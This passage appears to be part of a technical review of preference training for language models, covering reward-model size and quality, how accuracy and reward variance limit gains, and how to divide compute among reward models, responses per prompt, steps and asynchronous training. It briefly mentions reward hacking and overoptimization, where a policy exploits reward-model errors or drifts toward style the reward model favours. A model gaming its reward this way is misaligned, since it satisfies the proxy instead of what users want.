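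The check is inconclusive about which type of judge is better, but it casts doubt on the size of the gold model's preference. The gold ratings imply that the Answer-Only policies should have won about 69% and 82% of these comparisons. They won 43% and 63%, and the 95% intervals for both results exclude the implied values.

The second judge was never used to compare policies trained with reward models of different sizes, so the evidence for the size effect comes only from the gold model. The reward models were trained on the gold model's judgments, so a larger one may reproduce its preferences more closely, including any that human readers don't share. This could explain part of the effect. The Nemotron results make it less likely to be the whole explanation, since the Nemotron reward models were not trained to imitate the model that judged Arena Hard.

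### How a reward model limits the gain

A reward model can limit the policy by ranking responses wrongly. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards of the responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The reward model's accuracy on random pairs of these responses is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and best-of-N sampling achieves a share $\rho$ of the gain that a perfect reward model would give:

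| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 55% | 16% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 99% |

By this calculation, the increase in RewardBench accuracy from 92.0% to 95.2% between the smallest and largest Nemotron reward models should hardly matter. But benchmark pairs are often easier to rank than two answers from the same policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, five reward models correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of answer pairs from the policy they were about to train. At that level, a few points of accuracy matter much more, so a larger reward model could help considerably even if its benchmark score barely changes.

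Nearly equal scores are another limit, even when the ranking is correct. The same study proves that, under ordinary policy-gradient training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average variance of the proxy reward among the starting policy's responses, and other factors stay fixed. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. The result applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly moves can't improve by either measure.

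Extra parameters don't necessarily increase the variance. The pairwise judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because DPO gives a narrow win the same label as a clear one. The drawback is that judges are more likely to pick the wrong story when the two are almost equal.

The third limit is errors on responses unlike the reward model's training data. The Nemotron team found large reward models most useful here. They report that the 72-billion-parameter model performed better on such responses, while smaller ones gave more weight to style than to overall quality.

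Even a large reward model can fail to reward something users want. After training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, one 8-billion-parameter policy's score on IFEval, a test of exact instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The team thinks the reward model gave high scores to qualities that people generally like but that can conflict with strict instructions. A later stage with automatic checks for such instructions raised the score above its original level.

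### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge as it trained. The judge's accuracy on the gold model's labels rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. When they used the copies to train policies, the judge from step 250 produced a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. This experiment used 40,000 prompts instead of 90,000, and differences between single runs could explain the result.

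Training the judge still helped overall. With a fully trained 4-billion-parameter Thinking model as the judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With the original, untrained version of that judge, it peaked at only 542. The policy with the untrained judge was ahead at step 460 but behind ten steps earlier, so the final ranking means little.

Accuracy can be misleading because it counts every error equally. In DPO, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two responses' log ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, taking the better response first. If the judge labels the pair wrongly, the gradient of the loss changes by

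$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the pair. The size and direction of this change depend on the two responses. Suppose two judges each get 20 pairs in 100 wrong. One makes scattered mistakes on close calls, which partly cancel out. The other always prefers stories with a certain stock opening, so all 20 mistakes push the policy towards that opening. Both judges are 80% accurate, but the second will probably do more damage.

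The Thinking judges might also have learned reasoning that works only on human-written stories, because their training rewarded the verdict, not the steps leading to it. Raychev and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* provides a more controlled example. The study used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a public reward model as the gold reward. The team built five reward models from the same SFT model, so that size could not affect the comparison, and varied how many of their training pairs came from the policy. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked every response correctly but compressed the differences between scores. These are four of the six reward models, along with the gold reward itself, all put on a common scale:

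| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

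The compressed reward model improved the policy's gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the gold reward directly. Over longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner with the ordinary reward models and sometimes fell, so accuracy mattered more.

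After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the artificial reward model was included, and the study doesn't claim that accuracy is harmful in general.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model whose scores varied most produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not give the best gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a single benchmark ranking can't show.

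### Ratio, absolute size or quality?

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison across policies. Its reward models, called POLAR, first learn to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, then train on human rankings. During policy training, POLAR compares each new response with a reference answer and gives a higher reward to responses that resemble the reference in ways people value.

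The team trained four policies by PPO with POLAR and with existing reward models. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
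| Skywork, 27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR, 1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR, 7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

In 11 of 12 comparisons within a family, the larger reward model did better. But differences between families were often larger than differences within them. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model on three of the four policies, and the smallest POLAR model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model on all four. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, the smallest POLAR model produced a gain of 4.1 points, though it was about an eighteenth of the policy's size. WorldPM, at more than twice the policy's size, produced a gain of 2.7 points.

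POLAR has an advantage because comparing a response with a good answer is easier than judging it alone. Dou and colleagues measured how much this mattered by removing parts of the method, using the InternLM3 policy:

| Reward-model training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR method | 62.6 | 63.2 |

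Without reference answers or the extra pretraining, enlarging the reward model from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters added 2.1 points. Adding reference answers improved the smaller model almost as much, and the extra pretraining added another 3.2 points. With the full method, the larger size added only 0.6. Better training therefore replaced much of the benefit of size for this policy, though the Llama policy still gained 3.6 points from the larger POLAR model. The two sizes had scored about the same on preference tests, so those tests would not have predicted the difference.

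References don't explain the whole result, because the 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human rankings alone came within 0.8 points of WorldPM, which is about ten times larger.

The idea that the ratio between the two sizes matters has the least support. InstructGPT's reward model worked with policies both smaller and larger than itself, and POLAR's smallest model successfully trained a much larger policy. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, although a higher ratio should have helped if the ratio were the main limit. The cleanest comparisons held the policy fixed and changed the reward model, so they can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of absolute size. Raychev and colleagues varied policy size, but only with 4-billion-parameter judges. A proper test would train small and large policies with the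 same range of judge sizes and check whether gains level off at a larger judge size for larger policies.

Absolute size has better support, as long as the reward models share a family and training method. Quality has the strongest support, because changing the training data or method made large differences at a fixed size and sometimes let a small reward model beat a much larger one. Quality here means how well the reward model guides a particular policy during training, which benchmark accuracy only partly measures.

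The hypothetical project's 4-billion-parameter reward model is half the size of its policy, but that is not a reason to replace it. The developers should first test it on pairs of responses from their own policy. If it often ranks them wrongly, they could train it on some of those pairs and train a larger reward model on the same data. To see whether the larger one helps, they could train the policy briefly against each, have people compare the resulting answers, and check whether responses are simply getting longer.

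## How should a fixed compute budget be divided?

In preference training, using a larger reward model often adds little compute, because scoring a response takes much less compute than generating it and training on it. Sampling many more responses per prompt takes a lot of compute and usually improves the model less. There is little direct evidence for this, though, since most careful studies of how to divide compute use verifiable rewards.

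### Counting the operations

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter should change. GRPO processes each response token in four ways:

| Stage | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the response | $2P$ |
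| The reference policy scores it for the KL penalty | $2P$ |
| The reward model scores it | $2R$ |
| The policy trains on it | $6P$ |

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in the policy and $R$ the number in the reward model. For $k$ responses of $L$ tokens, the cost per prompt is therefore roughly

$$C \approx kL\,(10P + 2R)$$

If the reward model and the policy are the same size, the reward model accounts for a sixth of the total compute. It accounts for half only when it has five times as many parameters as the policy.

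If the invented project's 120,000 responses average 500 tokens, training its 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reward model takes about $5.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Training the reward model once on the 8,000 labelled responses adds only 2%. The table shows how much extra compute the project would need to double each input:

| Input doubled | Extra compute, relative to the original policy training |
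|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2% |
| Reward-model size | 11% |
| Policy size | 91% |
| Responses per prompt | 100% |
| Training steps | 100% |

Collecting another 12,000 comparisons would take little compute but cost at least $1,200 at Skywork's prices. If a GPU performs $2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, the whole policy run would cost about $22. Real runs are much less efficient, but even at twenty times that cost, the run would be cheaper than the cheapest labels. For a project this small, how compute is divided hardly matters. It matters more with larger models and longer runs, or when a language model supplies the labels.

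### What the estimate leaves out

The biggest omission from a count of operations is that generation is slow. A model writes one token at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step. When a response is already finished, the hardware can process all its tokens together. Software can also make a large difference to speed without changing the number of operations. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a library built for generation was 12 times as fast as a popular training library when both ran the same 7-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* reports processing 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second after a change of training framework.

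A larger reward model also needs more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model occupies 18 gigabytes and a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64, so using the larger one may require more GPUs even if it increases the number of operations only modestly.

The formula also assumes that the reward model scores responses without generating text. If a 32-billion-parameter judge instead writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning about each 500-token response, it processes four times as many tokens, and total compute with a 9-billion-parameter policy rises to 2.2 times the original amount. Most of the added work is generation, which is slow. In the content-moderation experiments, the judge's capacity limited how many responses per prompt the team could use.

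The compute estimate needs small corrections for other algorithms. PPO with a value function the size of the policy adds about $8P$, and training without a KL penalty subtracts $2P$.

### A larger reward model or more responses?

The formula can estimate the compute used to produce the GRPO results that Hou and colleagues obtained with a 9-billion-parameter policy. The SFT model averaged 50.7 on the same five benchmarks.

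| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Relative cost | Average score | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 1.4 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
| 9B | 16 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 2.4 |
| 32B | 16 | 5.7 | 53.9 | 3.2 |

The larger reward model added 1.6 points and used about 40% more compute. Quadrupling the responses added 1.1 points and used 300% more compute. With the larger reward model in place, quadrupling the responses added only 0.3 points.

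A fairer comparison would use the same amount of extra compute for each. An extra 43% would allow about 5.7 responses per prompt instead of 4. If the score rises by a constant amount with each doubling of responses, that would add about 0.3 points, still much less than 1.6. With PPO, the larger reward model also helped more, adding 1.2 points compared with 0.7 from the extra responses.

These are single runs with small differences between them, and a higher learning rate might have helped the larger batches. The results are a good reason to try a larger reward model before sampling many more responses, but mainly for reasoning tasks, where the reward models were trained on correctness labels. The smaller reward model did better on chat.

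### Why the best choice depends on the budget

Khatri and colleagues designed their saturating curve, fitted to runs with verifiable rewards, partly to compare training recipes at different budgets. The curve separates the ceiling $A$ from efficiency, which depends on the midpoint $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and the steepness $B$. A change to the recipe can improve one while making the other worse. For example, suppose one recipe can gain at most 10 points and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, while another can gain 16 points but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. With $B = 2$ for both, the gains are:

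| GPU-hours | Efficient recipe | Recipe with the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 8,000 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| 16,000 | 10.0 | 15.1 |

A developer who compared the recipes after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the first, which is a mistake if the real run will last 8,000.

Khatri and colleagues found this pattern with two inputs. Raising the maximum response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Small batches also looked better at first, but larger ones later overtook them. By contrast, a much larger model, with 17 billion parameters active per token, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, though it may have had a head start.

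Many projects never train long enough for their scores to level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating curve with a simpler one in which the score rises by a constant amount for each doubling of compute. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. The simpler curve is enough for deciding whether to double the compute of a short run, but it has no ceiling, so it can't be used to predict which recipe will score highest after a much longer run.

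Neither curve can go down, which limits their use in preference training. They could describe the proxy reward, or the gold reward before overoptimization begins, but they could not show the point at which more compute starts to lower the gold reward.

### Responses, prompts and steps

Cheng and colleagues studied how to divide the compute spent on sampling, using 0-or-1 verifiable rewards and about 120,000 GPU-hours. The number of responses in a run is

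$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of responses per problem, and $M$ the number of steps. With a fixed $C$, sampling more responses per problem means taking fewer steps or using fewer problems at each step.

Runs with small $n$ improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with larger $n$ kept improving for longer. The best $n$ therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. That limit was lower on hard problems, because many of the extra responses went to problems the policy still couldn't solve. The team suggests choosing $n$ to suit the budget, using the fewest problems per batch that keep training stable, and using the remaining compute for more training steps.

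Khatri and colleagues found that the division between prompts and responses hardly mattered. They varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32, adjusting the number of prompts to keep the batch size fixed, and got almost identical curves. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result because they tested a much wider range, up to 2,048 responses per prompt.

The best split can also depend on what the developer wants. Cheng and colleagues found that on easy problems, a larger $n$ mainly made the policy more consistent, so that all four of its attempts were correct more often. On hard problems, it mainly increased the chance that at least one attempt was correct. Consistency matters more for a chatbot that gives each user one answer than for a system that can check several answers and keep the best.

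For preference rewards, the guidance on dividing compute between prompts and responses is theoretical. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that strongly favours new prompts over more responses to each prompt, if every response takes the same compute and prompts take none. If reading each prompt also takes compute, the best number of responses per prompt grows as the two-thirds power of the compute for reading a prompt divided by the compute for writing one response. An eightfold increase in that ratio would justify four times as many responses per prompt. Summarizing long documents would therefore justify more responses per prompt than answering short questions.

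### Model size, learning and feedback

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tried to divide a fixed budget among all the main uses of compute. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO with two responses per prompt. Some rewards came from rules that checked the answer and others from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution; none came from human preferences.

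Larger policies trained for far fewer steps on the same compute. At the middle budget, the smallest policy could train for up to 105 steps and the largest for about 22. The best runs used about 72% of their compute to update the policy when rules supplied the reward, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model did.

The compute used by the reward model itself may explain nearly all of the difference between those percentages, so they may not be a reason to spend less on learning when feedback takes more compute. Wilhelm and Kao used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, and counted each update as about 85% of its full compute. If generation takes the usual two operations per parameter, training takes six before that reduction, and the policy trains once on every token it writes, any run with a 3-billion-parameter policy would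 spend 72% of its compute on updates without a reward model and 43% with one. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean such reward models require less learning.

Other results from the study are also weak evidence for any particular split. In the experiment across model sizes, assuming the split had no effect predicted the reward better than any fitted curve. The best policies for the five types of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, differences that could easily be due to chance. A judge of reasoning quality preferred runs with a middling number of updates, while final-answer accuracy was usually highest with the most updates.

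*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* has much cleaner results, but they come from agents trained to play two video games, with the game score as the reward. For each budget, the team searched for the best model size, batch size and learning rate, then used the trends to predict the best settings for larger runs. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large and learned from about 3.7 times as much play. The best batch size was 1.8 to 2.5 times as large, and the best learning rate hardly changed. In tests at ten times the compute, the predicted model size was 31% too large in one game and 3% too large in the other, with little loss in performance.

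These ratios probably don't carry over to language models. The game agents were trained from scratch, whereas a developer of a language model chooses among pretrained models that already differ in ability. The method could still be useful, because small experiments use little compute and can help choose settings for a large run. But it can fail: in one game, a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one as the budget grew, because the agents were abandoning one skill for a more rewarding one.

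A developer who also controls the earlier training stages has to divide the budget across all of them. In the chess-puzzle experiments by Shen and colleagues, where the reward was verifiable, extra pretraining was the better use of compute at small total budgets, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the total grew. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies the split between example answers and data for preference training or reinforcement learning. Too few examples leave a weak policy that later training can't improve much, and too many leave little of the budget for feedback. With larger models, a wider range of splits worked nearly as well as the best one, so a wrong guess does less harm.

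The content-moderation results, which used partly verifiable rewards, suggest that too much of the budget can also go to example answers. Reinforcement learning typically raised the share of violations caught by another 5 to 15 percentage points after supervised training on thousands of examples, but it added less after training on tens of thousands.

### Saving time by training on older responses

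A developer can also get more from a budget by keeping the GPUs busy. In ordinary online training, the policy generates a batch of responses, trains on it, and only then generates the next. If some GPUs handle generation and others handle training, each group sits idle while the other works. Asynchronous training runs both at once, so a step takes $\max(G, T)$ instead of $G + T$, where $G$ is the generation time and $T$ is the training time. This can at most double the speed, and only when $G = T$.

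The drawback is that the policy trains on responses from an earlier version of itself. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect with preference rewards, on a summarization task like the one Stiennon and colleagues used. They had a policy write between 1 and 64 batches of responses before training on them, so the later batches were increasingly out of date by the time it reached them. With PPO, two batches worked about as well as one, but win rates fell as the number grew. All the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but those with older data moved along it more slowly.

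Online DPO was the most robust to old responses and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Larger policies were also more robust to old responses. Enlarging the reward model didn't improve this robustness, although it reduced overoptimization.

The team then built an asynchronous system that trained on responses only one step old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way took 38% less time than with synchronous training and won the same share of comparisons with human-written answers, 57.2%. A smaller model trained on grade-school mathematics with verifiable rewards also matched its synchronous score, in 129 minutes instead of 218. The synchronous chatbot run left some GPUs idle at every step, so a better-engineered synchronous run would narrow the difference in training time.

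If generation or training still has to wait for the other, the developer can give the waiting side more work. When generation is slower, the developer can train the policy two or three times on each batch. When training is slower, the developer can have the policy generate four responses per prompt and train on only the best and the worst. With the second approach, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy reached nearly the same win rate as in synchronous training, 2.5 times as fast. Both approaches moved the policy further from the SFT model for the same win rate, which makes reward hacking more likely.

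Studies with verifiable rewards have used older responses than this. *Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system, found little difference in final accuracy between synchronous training and asynchronous training at ratios of 2 and 8. The ratio limits how old the responses can get. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when training could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. Their asynchronous design mainly improved efficiency and had little effect on the performance ceiling.

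Much older responses can make training collapse. The update weights each response by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the older policy that generated it. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a few responses can get very large weights and dominate the update. If one response in a batch of 100 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the batch is worth only about four equally weighted responses. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

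Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the highest safe learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the samples. A developer who refreshes it every 16 updates instead of every 4 would need to cut the learning rate to about a quarter, which may cancel much of the time saved by refreshing less often. A smaller cut may only postpone the collapse. Among runs that eventually collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time to collapse, so a short test may not reveal that a setup is unstable.

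### Where to spend the next unit

For a developer who already has comparisons, a reward model and an online training run with one response per prompt, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Use fast generation software and, if GPUs are idle, train on responses one step old. This costs almost no extra compute.
2. Increase the number of responses per prompt to about four. Hou and colleagues recommend four to eight.
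3. Improve the reward model, first with better labels and then with more parameters.
4. Try a few learning rates and KL penalties in short runs.
5. Train for more steps, replacing prompts that have become too easy, for as long as human judges or a gold reward show improvement.
6. Sample more than about eight responses per prompt.

The last two steps are the least certain, since no preference study has compared them using the same amount of compute. Whether to train a larger policy is a separate decision. A larger policy usually finishes with a higher score but takes more compute every time someone uses it.

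When there are few comparisons, the budget should go to more preference labels before any extra policy training, because the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived means further optimization would then gain nothing.

A very large reward model also changes the order. If it has five times as many parameters as the policy, doubling its size increases training compute by 50%, compared with about 17% when the two are the same size. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs a lot of compute even at a smaller size. For chat, the developer should first check in a short run that training with a larger reward model leads to answers people prefer.

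With verifiable rewards, there may be no reward model to improve and no reward model errors for the policy to exploit. More steps, larger batches and more responses per prompt then become the top priorities for compute, especially in long runs with many distinct problems.
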